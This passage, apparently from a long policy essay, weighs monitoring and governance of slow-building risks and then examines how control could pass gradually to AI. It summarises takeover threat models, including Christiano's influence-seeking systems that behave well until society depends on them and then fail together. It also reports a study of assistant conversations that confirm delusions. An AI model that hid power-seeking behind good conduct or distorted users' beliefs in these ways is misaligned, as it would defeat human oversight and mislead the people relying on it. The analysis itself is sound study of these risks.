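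She had other worries about uncoordinated action. When one region restricts emissions, factories may move to places with weaker rules, so total emissions fall by less than the region's own figures suggest. Firms can also exploit differences between schemes. Under a UN programme that awarded credits for cutting emissions in developing countries, almost 30 per cent of the credits came from destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that arises in making refrigerants. Producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerants, and some appear to have produced the gas mainly to be paid for destroying it.

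A system without a centre might also have nobody to notice when its total effort is too small. This is no longer true of climate change, since UNEP has published 17 annual reports on the gap between the emissions cuts countries have pledged and the cuts needed. But UNEP cannot make any country increase its pledge. According to the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, governments are expected to address the shortfall at a review in 2028. Meanwhile, every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

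The figures can even improve when a major contributor leaves. In 2026 the gap between what countries had promised and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow. The Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP had removed the American pledge from its calculations. Other governments had made little overall progress in matching their policies to their promises.

### What defenders reply

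Defenders of the agreement can point out that emissions would probably be higher without it. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, and solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts. Some of this would have happened anyway as the technology improved. The outlook can also worsen. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, and the 2026 report raised this to 2.6°C because of the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

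In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Elinor Ostrom argues that a policy adopted only at global level is unlikely to earn enough trust from citizens and firms. She also doubts that a single governmental unit would end free riding. The American withdrawal supports this doubt, because a government that leaves a largely voluntary agreement would probably refuse a strict one. Ostrom calls an international treaty a major step that leaders should take as soon as they can agree, and she never proposes that cities and firms could replace it, but she thinks waiting for one would be the riskiest course.

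The cost of action may also matter more than the number of authorities. Each large emitter's national government has power over the country's electricity plants, but many choose not to use it fully. The pledge gap therefore doesn't prove that a world climate authority would have done better. It does show that many authorities can share a goal, watch one another and learn for over a decade, and still do too little together to meet it.

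### Dividing the owner's tasks

Polycentric governance seems to divide an owner's work rather than remove the need for it. Many bodies can look for early signs of trouble, try out remedies and enforce rules on their own territory, and for some of these tasks several bodies are better than one. Setting the overall limit is much harder to leave to them. Someone must decide how much total pumping or pollution is acceptable, and someone must act if the separate efforts are not enough.

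A single agency does not have to do all the work. Near Los Angeles, a court limited groundwater pumping, and a replenishment district makes up the shortfall. The district can buy more water and raise its charge if the water table keeps falling even when every user obeys the limits. No institution has a comparable role for the climate. If every country keeps its pledge and the world still gets too warm, no institution has a duty to make further cuts or the power to order them.

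## Can shared monitoring make up for a missing owner?

UNEP's yearly reports have not closed the gap between climate pledges and the Paris goal. But governments accept shared monitoring more readily than most remedies, because sharing data is easier for them than giving up power. Monitoring provides only information, so how much it helps depends on who receives a warning and what they have to do about it.

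### Tracking resistant infections

The WHO launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) in 2015. When a doctor sends a blood or urine sample to a laboratory, the staff identify the bacterium and test which antibiotics work against it. Countries collect these routine results and send them to the WHO in a standard format. The WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. It estimates that about one in six infections in 2023 was resistant, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in 40 per cent of the bacterium-drug combinations it tracked over time.

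The number of countries reporting data grew from 25 in 2016 to 104 in 2023. But only 7 of the 35 countries in the Americas took part, and fewer than half of the 104 said they had all the recommended parts of a surveillance system. South Centre's *Meeting the 2030 Target on Reducing the Global Burden of AMR* (2026) reports that low-income countries supplied 0.6 per cent of the bloodstream samples. High-income countries supplied two-thirds, although two-thirds of deaths from bloodstream infections occurred elsewhere.

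Countries that test little tend to report the most antibiotic resistance, and part of this may be due to which patients they test. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 infections are resistant, but doctors mainly send samples from patients whose first antibiotic failed. If the laboratory receives samples from 80 of the resistant cases and 90 of the other 900, it will find 47 per cent resistance when the true rate is 10 per cent.

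Knight, in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, finds the trends more informative. As a country tests more widely, this bias should shrink and measured resistance should fall, so if resistance rises instead, the rise is probably real. In bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, resistance to imipenem, an important antibiotic, rose by about 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double in five years.

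Governments have responded mostly with plans. According to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries had a plan against resistance in 2026, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries reported that they had funded theirs and fully carried it out. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show that surveillance prompted the plans, since the WHO had already asked every country for one in 2015.

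GLASS covers only human infections. *One in Six Bacterial Infections Is Antibiotic Resistant* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health had only just launched an observatory for resistance in livestock, and that its earlier data came from different and less transparent methods. Monitoring also depends on donors. In 2025 the UK withdrew its money from the Fleming Fund, which had helped 25 poorer countries monitor resistance, and the fund closed.

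### Measuring groundwater from orbit

Satellites can detect groundwater loss even where a government keeps its well records secret. The GRACE mission, run by American and German agencies, did this from 2002 to 2017, and a second pair of satellites has continued the work since 2018. In each pair, one satellite follows the other about 220 kilometres behind. When the first approaches a region with more mass, gravity pulls it ahead and the distance between them grows slightly, then shrinks as the second catches up. Researchers use a month of these measurements to map the Earth's gravity. Over land, most of the month-to-month change in gravity comes from water.

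To isolate the change in groundwater, researchers take the total change in a region's water and subtract the changes in soil, snow, rivers and lakes. If a region has lost the equivalent of a 10-centimetre layer of water and models attribute 6 centimetres to these other stores, the remaining 4 are groundwater. A 2-centimetre error in the models would change the groundwater estimate by half.

The maps also lack detail below a few hundred kilometres, so they cannot show which farm or district is overpumping. In 2009 a team led by NASA reported that north-western India had lost more than 100 cubic kilometres of groundwater in six years. The plains of the Indus and Ganges are still among the regions losing the most.

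California's legislature did act in 2014, during a severe drought, when it required local agencies to bring the worst-affected groundwater basins into balance by about 2040. Satellite data probably strengthened the case, but dry wells were harder to ignore. The agencies also rely on wells to check their progress.

### A dashboard for the financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board, which can warn governments but not command them, publishes a quarterly risk dashboard with indicators of debt, property prices, market stress and bank health across the EU. One composite measure covers five parts of the financial system and rises most when several are under stress at once. The Board uses the dashboard as one input to its discussions and cautions against drawing mechanical conclusions from it.

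In September 2022 the Board issued its first general warning about the whole EU financial system. Several countries then required banks to hold more capital, but some had already decided to do so, and inflation and the war in Ukraine had made the danger plain. It is therefore hard to tell how much the dashboard contributed. Its clearest advantage over the other two systems is that its users include supervisors who can change the rules for banks.

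### When four weak signals make a strong one

Pooling data can reveal a trend that no single authority would notice. Suppose finance, media, public administration and defence each have an indicator of human influence, and each indicator has drifted from its normal level by 1.5 standard deviations, or 1.5 times the typical size of its random ups and downs. Each authority raises the alarm at 2 standard deviations, so a typical reading would not trigger an alarm in any of them.

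Suppose somebody averages the four readings. The average drift is still 1.5, but the random movements partly cancel out. If they are independent, the noise in an average of *n* readings is 1/√*n* of the noise in one, so averaging four readings halves it. The pooled signal is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3, well above the alarm level.

The result is much weaker if the same events disturb all four sectors. When every pair of readings has a correlation of *ρ*, the noise in the average is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*). For four readings and a correlation of 0.5, the noise is about 0.79, so the pooled signal is about 1.9 and no alarm sounds. Adding sectors would hardly help, since a hundred would raise the signal to only 2.1.

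These are averages, and actual readings vary around them by chance. A single sector's reading would cross the alarm level about 31 per cent of the time. The pooled indicator would cross it 84 per cent of the time if the noise is independent and 46 per cent if it is correlated.

If analysts knew what caused the shared noise, such as a recession, and could measure and subtract its effect on all four sectors, the pooled signal in the correlated case would rise to about 4.2. But they would have to estimate that effect from other data, because the movement the four indicators share also includes the drift they are looking for, and subtracting all of it would hide that drift.

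Pooling can also hide a problem in one sector. If only one sector drifts by 1.5 and the noise is independent, the pooled signal is 0.75. Authorities therefore need both the separate and the pooled indicators. They also have to share readings that look harmless, which they have little reason to do unless someone requires it.

### From warning to response

A correct warning can go unanswered for years. Boin and colleagues recall that the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the actor Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, though it had been killing Americans for years. In The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), a WHO official said that resistant infections, unlike Covid-19, had killed people for years without causing the alarm they deserved.

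Officials sometimes have good reasons to wait. If random movements follow a normal distribution, an alarm level of 2 standard deviations produces a false alarm in 2.3 per cent of readings, or about once in 11 years with quarterly data. A level of 1.5 produces a false alarm about every four years. The lower level catches real drift sooner, but a minister who has acted on one false alarm may ignore the next alarm.

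A threshold agreed in advance makes waiting harder to justify. International banking rules provide one for the capital buffer that banks build up in good times. Supervisors compare private-sector credit, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. If credit is less than 2 percentage points above trend, the suggested buffer is zero. At 10 points or more, it is 2.5 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 per cent.

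National authorities can depart from this guide, and sometimes they should. If credit is 150 per cent of GDP and GDP falls by 5 per cent, the ratio rises to about 158 per cent without any new lending. A mechanical rule could then require banks to hold more capital in a recession, when they should be lending. EU authorities can still use their judgement, but they have to publish the guide's figure and justify their decision.

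Who receives the warning also matters. California's groundwater law names local agencies, requires them to set minimum water levels for their wells, and lets the state intervene if they fail. The state first used that power in 2024. The European Board likewise addresses its recommendations to particular authorities, which must reply, and it publishes assessments of their replies. A reply takes little effort and may be evasive, but parliaments and journalists can check it. A health ministry has no comparable duty to reply when its figures in GLASS deteriorate.

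### When an indicator becomes a target

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. People change their behaviour to improve the figure being tracked, which makes it a less accurate measure of the problem.

A UN target for 2030 is for at least 70 per cent of the antibiotics people use to come from the "Access" group, the WHO's recommended first choices. Their share was about 53 per cent in 2022. A country could reach the target by replacing other antibiotics with Access ones, or by adding unnecessary Access doses. If it used 53 Access doses and 47 others, adding 57 Access doses would raise the share to 110 out of 157, or 70 per cent, but would also increase total use by more than half. A second target limiting total use would prevent this.

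The UN's target for deaths has a different weakness. It is measured against an estimate for 2019 that South Centre argues may be too high for poorer countries, because much of the data came from specialised hospitals with sicker patients. Better data could therefore lower the estimated number of deaths without saving anyone. Researchers can avoid counting this as progress by recalculating the 2019 figure with the new data each time they measure.

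### Indicators for a gradual loss of control to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to measure whether people are gradually losing control to AI. Its economic indicators include labour's and AI's separate shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content AI produces, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Political indicators include the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security. The paper also calls for early warnings of feedback between these areas, for example through AI's role in lobbying.

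Some of these indicators would be hard to interpret. Labour's share of GDP in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would stand out. But trade or weaker unions could also cause one. The share could even hold steady while people lost influence. For example, a bank might keep all its loan officers and have them approve whatever the AI recommends. A rule that a person must make every major decision could encourage this, because the official figures would look reassuring.

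Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement, and at what level the loss of influence becomes critical. Without knowing that level, nobody can agree on a threshold in advance.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

One of the few large measurements so far concerns individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. In a test, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, a fairly lenient standard.

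The ratings mostly describe potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does afterwards. The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

| Risk to the user | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
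| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day that would be 76,000 a day. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

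Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

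Users rated conversations with such potential higher than average. A company that judged its assistant by user approval could therefore mistake a growing problem for success. Ratings fell below average only when users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values, which they often regretted.

The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation separately. It provides little evidence about whether a ministry or a bank still controls its own decisions. Other developers could repeat it, since the researchers published their prompts and rating scales. But if they all used the same model to rate conversations, they would share its errors, and pooling their results would help less than the number of conversations suggests.

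### Who collects the figures and who must act?

Statistical offices and AI developers also publish some relevant data. Eurostat surveys firms every year about their use of AI. Since early 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has classified conversations with Claude by job task and by whether users work with the model or hand the task over to it. Neither was designed to trigger a response.

| Indicator | Who collects it | Who must act if it worsens |
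|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP; firms' use of AI | Statistical offices | Nobody in particular |
| AI's own share of GDP; corporate decisions made by AI | Apparently no regular official series | Nobody |
| Effects of chatbots on users' beliefs and decisions | Developers, from their own records, and some academics | No one body for the overall trend; a developer can change its own product |
| AI's share of popular content | Researchers, occasionally | Nobody in particular |
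| AI's role in government | Some governments, in partial registers of the systems they use | Each department, for its own systems |
| AI's role in defence | Armed forces, mostly in secret | Each government, for its own forces |

No institution appears to combine these figures into a single indicator of human influence. No one seems to regularly publish how often officials overrule AI advice, or how long a bank or ministry could keep working without its AI systems. Those two figures would probably be better measures of control than the number of organisations that use AI.

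Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises draw money and staff away from slow problems until institutions can no longer analyse them. Sahoo doubts that procedures for challenging AI decisions would be enough. In the paper's simulations, they delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 but do not prevent it. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real governments. The concern about staff is more persuasive, because an agency that has handed its analysis to AI may have nobody left who can check whether a warning is right.

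## How could control pass to AI gradually, without anyone deciding it?

An agency that can no longer check its own warnings has lost some control, although nobody decided it should. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control in much the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties human agency to people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A hospital that relies on an AI system to plan its staff rota has only delegated a task if it could take the job back next month. It loses control if it can't take the job back, or can't tell when it should.

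### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start with the reasons institutions serve people. Some of these are formal powers, such as voters' power to dismiss a government and customers' power to stop buying. Institutions also need people's labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff. Workers can strike, officials can object, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so people have some influence even where elections are weak.

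AI would remove much of that need if it became better or cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions and keeping others company. Competition would then push institutions to use it. Suppose two haulage firms each charge £100 for a delivery, which costs them £97 with human managers and would cost £90 with AI ones. If one firm automates, it can cut its price to £95 and still earn £5. If the other matches that price, it loses £2 on every delivery until it automates too. Its owner may want to keep her managers, but she probably can't for long unless a rule binds both firms. States that compete for investment or military strength face similar pressure.

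As institutions need people less, formal controls weaken as well. Ministers might still pass laws but rely on AI to advise them, draft the text and explain existing law. An official who can't follow the reasoning behind a recommendation is in a poor position to overrule it.

Control could pass to AI gradually without any AI system seeking power. Farmers can empty an aquifer even though none of them wants that, because each has a good reason to pump. Similarly, people could lose control even if each institution has a good reason to replace people with AI and each AI system does the job it was given. A system that did seek power would add to the danger.

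### One town and four offices

Sensible decisions could add up, as in this invented case. A port town loses its ferry company. The regional bank has recently replaced its loan officers with an AI system that predicts defaults more accurately and answers in minutes, as its competitors' systems do. The system lowers its forecast for the town, so fewer shops get loans.

The regional newspaper uses AI to choose and write most of its local stories, because it would otherwise have closed. The system favours stories that many people read. Few readers outside the port care about its shops, so the paper hardly covers them.

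As shops close, more people claim benefits. The benefits office now uses AI to assess claims, which has cut the waiting time from ten weeks to two days. The system flags the sudden rise in claims from the town as possible fraud and delays payments. Officers may overrule it, but each now handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds per case.

Meanwhile, a military staff uses AI to plan its supply routes so it can keep pace with rival forces. The system detects that the port's repair firms are failing and recommends moving a depot elsewhere. The commander agrees. The move eliminates more jobs, and the bank's system lowers its forecast again.

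Nobody decided to run down the town. Each office can show the mayor that its system did what it was asked and outperformed the people it replaced.

A town could decline like this without any AI. The loss of control appears when people try to reverse the decline. The bank no longer employs anyone who knows the local businesses, and the paper has no reporter there. If the benefits office went back to assessing claims by hand, the ten-week wait would return. Each office could have kept some experienced staff in reserve, but it would have paid the whole cost while much of the benefit went to the town and the other offices. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, partly because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop.

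The government could still instruct all four systems to give more weight to the town's survival. That would work if someone had authority over all four offices, understood how they affected one another and wanted to help.

### How losses spread between the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar effects between the economy, the state and culture. Companies that profit from AI can spend money on lobbying and media, which gives them influence over the state and culture. Culture shapes what voters ask for and whether they see handing decisions to AI as normal. The state, in turn, decides who may own property, what companies must disclose and what schools teach.

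A simple equation shows how much these links matter. Suppose AI directly reduces human influence in each of the three systems by *d*, and each point of influence lost in the other two, on average, costs a further *f* points. The total loss *x* in each system is then:

x = d + fx, so x = d/(1 − f)

If *d* is 20 per cent and *f* is 0.5, the first loss of 20 points leads to further losses of 10, 5 and so on, for a total of 40 per cent. If *f* is 0.8, the total is 100 per cent, and people have no influence left. But *f* can also be negative. If it is -0.5, people respond to each point lost elsewhere by winning back half a point, and the total loss is about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *f* or established whether it is positive.

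### The shifted burden

People often propose using one system to repair another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the state could tax the companies that use it and pay everyone an income. Suppose a household earns £3,000 a month and pays £600 in tax, which leaves £2,400. After automation it earns £600, pays no tax and receives £1,800 from the state. It still has £2,400, but three-quarters of that now depends on a political decision. The state also no longer gets any tax from the household's work, so it has less reason to listen to the household.

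Redistribution therefore makes people rely on the state rather than the economy for protection, just as the state comes to need them less. In an online discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, one of the paper's authors pointed out that owning shares doesn't solve this problem, because property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. Another participant noted that wages limit the damage, since someone who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

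*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares this future with countries that live on oil revenue and so have less incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries illustrate a different danger, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome seems to depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives. The paper recommends that governments adopt the tax before they lose their reason to do so. But a state that lives on such a tax has an interest in AI replacing more workers.

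### Earlier versions

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of control that starts with AI making it easier to pursue goals that people can measure. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and trial and error will find whichever method improves the figures. People would correct such measures until the systems became too complex for them to reason about. Christiano also fears that training will produce some systems that seek influence. These would behave well while doing so gained them influence, and stop once society depended on automation too heavily to recover if many systems failed together. That failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyber attack or another vulnerable moment. He describes both dangers as consequences of failing to build AI that tries to do what people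 intend.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. One type arises when many separate groups build the technology and nobody in particular is responsible. The paper's main illustration is a fictional "production web", which begins when managers use software to automate their own jobs. Automated companies then prefer to trade with others that are equally fast, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms supply one another without needing people. Auditors find no records they can understand, and board members can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time people agree that the companies don't, everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

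Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which harms such as disinformation, cyber attacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Suppose a country can withstand a shock of up to 100 units, and smaller harms reduce that limit by 5 a year. A shock of 30 would do little lasting damage in the first year but cause a collapse in year 15, when the limit is down to 25. An inquiry might blame the shock and overlook the smaller harms that came before it.

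| Version | What drives the loss | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some systems seek influence | People slowly lose their influence, or automated systems suddenly break down |
| Critch and Russell | Automated companies trade with one another and stop needing people | The companies use up resources people need |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | A further shock causes collapse |
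| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions of all kinds stop needing people | People permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state |

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe depends least on faults in any one AI system. That makes it the hardest to prevent by testing systems separately. It is also the hardest to prove wrong, because no particular failure has to occur.

### Would people put up with it?

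In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In the equation above, they assume that *f* is positive. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they treat people as onlookers, whereas disruptive technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

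He also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union has stronger social protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. People in one region could lose influence without the same happening everywhere, and people elsewhere could learn from it.

The history is less reassuring than it looks. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. They also assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt. Jedlička's best answer is that people may act in anticipation of advanced AI, while employers and governments still need them, and so prevent what they fear. He doesn't claim that they will succeed, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time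 before any revolt.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Another view is that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which had large effects but took decades to spread. Organisations have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and meet legal requirements before they can use a new technology for important work. Meanwhile, people find new jobs, many of them supervising AI systems, and institutions adapt.

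This objection is strong if AI always leaves people plenty of work that it cannot do better or more cheaply, because institutions will still need them. It is weaker if AI only takes longer to overtake people. Slow change gives institutions time to respond, but groundwater levels and antibiotic resistance also changed slowly, and many governments did little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the problem until it is easier to understand. Waiting is reasonable for research that will be easier later, but risky for skills and legal powers that institutions may lose in the meantime.

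### Do owners and voters keep control?

People may still own AI even if it does all the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human owners would receive the profits, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and every reason to stay in charge. A few people would then likely hold extreme power, which the essay considers a serious danger but a different one from humans losing control to AI. Its author guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose control to AI that reliably follows human intentions than to face either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't follow them.

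A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that people can keep formal power without having real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends the money. A government's AI might likewise serve the state as an institution, while the people nominally in charge approved whatever it proposed. If it served one leader personally instead, a republic could become a dictatorship. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I lost a war and was executed. The British example shows that formal and real power can separate, but not that this would happen peacefully.

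The disagreement depends partly on how well AI follows human intentions and partly on whose loss of control counts. If a few hundred people kept control, the claim that all humans lose it would be false, but everyone else would still have lost it.

Voters might prevent that. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Yet *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at its people's expense, and that both can lose control at once. Elections protect people only if the winners can direct the systems that carry out policy and voters can find out what those systems do.

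The critical essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today to notice and correct their mistakes. If many already do this badly, AI may be less to blame for the decline, but remedies that rely on those institutions are also less likely to work.

### What has been observed and what is forecast

In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between many companies' trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell cite the crash as a case in which automation did harm although nobody in particular was responsible. But the damage was sudden and people could reverse it, so the crash is weak evidence for a slow and permanent loss of control.

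| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automated systems run by different organisations cause harm together | Observed, as in the flash crash |
| Many organisations depend on the same few AI suppliers | Observed: three companies had 88% of business use of language models through direct software connections, according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* |
| States that don't depend on taxing their citizens give them less say | Observed in some oil states, with exceptions such as Norway |
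| People organise against the use of AI | Observed, but not on a scale that has stopped its spread |
| Competition drives people out of most important roles | Forecast |
| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Forecast |
| People can no longer reverse the change | Forecast |

The steps that would turn ordinary automation into a loss of control are still forecasts. Labour's share of American income has not collapsed, and the studies discussed here don't show a whole society losing the ability to change course. Early evidence could come from organisations that try to take work back from AI. If a bank or a benefits office can have people making the decisions again within a few months at a tolerable cost, it still has control over that work. If it finds that the staff, skills and records are gone, the most worrying part of the forecast has begun to come true there.

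## Which public bodies would answer for a gradual loss of control to AI?

If a bank or a benefits office could no longer take its work back from AI, somebody outside it would have to notice and be able to act. Each of the four offices in the invented port town has some kind of overseer. Financial regulators supervise the bank, a data protection authority can examine how the benefits office decides claims, and a defence ministry directs the military staff. A media regulator covers at least the platforms where people find the newspaper's stories. But none of these overseers would have to examine the four systems' combined effect on the town.

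### Finance

Financial regulators have stronger powers over the use of AI than most public bodies, because they can already tell banks how to manage risk. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published a study of AI in lending, trading and cyber attacks, and of firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. The committee was concerned that many firms might make the same mistake at once.

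The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January that the government, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI, and it wanted more than studies (Deschamps Marquis, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three-quarters of British financial firms already used AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it.

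Regulators are starting to supervise some of those companies. In November 2025 EU authorities named 19 technology suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical to finance, which brings them under direct oversight. The British Treasury can designate suppliers in a similar way. This oversight covers whether a supplier's service is secure and keeps running, but not whether a bank still employs people who could do the work themselves.

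The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies. It can make recommendations but can't bind its members. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data.

All these bodies look for threats to the financial system or its customers. The bank in the port town could replace every loan officer and refuse loans to half the shops, which might even reduce its losses, and still satisfy its regulators as long as it stayed solvent and treated applicants lawfully.

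### Media

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring anyone to judge AI's effect on public debate. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services could harm fundamental rights, elections or "civic discourse", among other things, and to reduce the risks they find. Outside auditors check their work, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

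In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, an AI chatbot that can make images. It also extended an older inquiry to cover X's plan to let a Grok-based system choose what users see. The extended inquiry is closer to a gradual loss of control, since such a system would decide which stories millions of people read.

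The Act also requires a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the large platforms. This gives the Commission and national regulators a combined view of one part of the media, but it does not cover a newspaper that uses AI to choose and write its stories. A separate EU law, the AI Act, requires publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. There are good reasons to keep governments out of newsrooms, but doing so means that no public body can easily find out how much of the editing people still do.

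The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records evidence that Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gave to MPs and peers in February. He said that Ofcom's powers apply to particular uses of AI within the sectors Parliament has given it. Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and was investigating X over Grok, but some chatbots and image generators fell at the edge of its online safety powers or outside them. The government has since sought powers to bring more chatbots within the law.

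### Public administration

Audit offices can look across a whole government, so they are best placed to notice a general decline in officials' ability to do their own work. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in 70 central government organisations. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register. The UK's National Audit Office found the same year that 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI. Auditors can publish such findings and recommend changes, but they can't switch off a system. They also choose their subjects, so they may not return to this one every year.

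Data protection authorities have more power over individual systems. European law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 but kept safeguards, such as the right to human review. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations must consult the office about some high-risk uses of personal data. The office cannot veto new AI products, and neither can Ofcom or the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

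She described one failure, in which the tax authority tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some had flown out but come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. An error like this harms identifiable people, who can complain, and a regulator can order a correction. It would be much harder to complain that an office had become unable to decide cases without its system.

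The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law. It classes many AI systems used to decide on benefits, policing, migration and court cases as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can override them and stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much. Public bodies that use them must assign trained staff to oversee them and must assess their effects on fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Even then, an agency can comply by keeping enough staff to supervise the system, including when that is too few to do the work without it.

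### Defence

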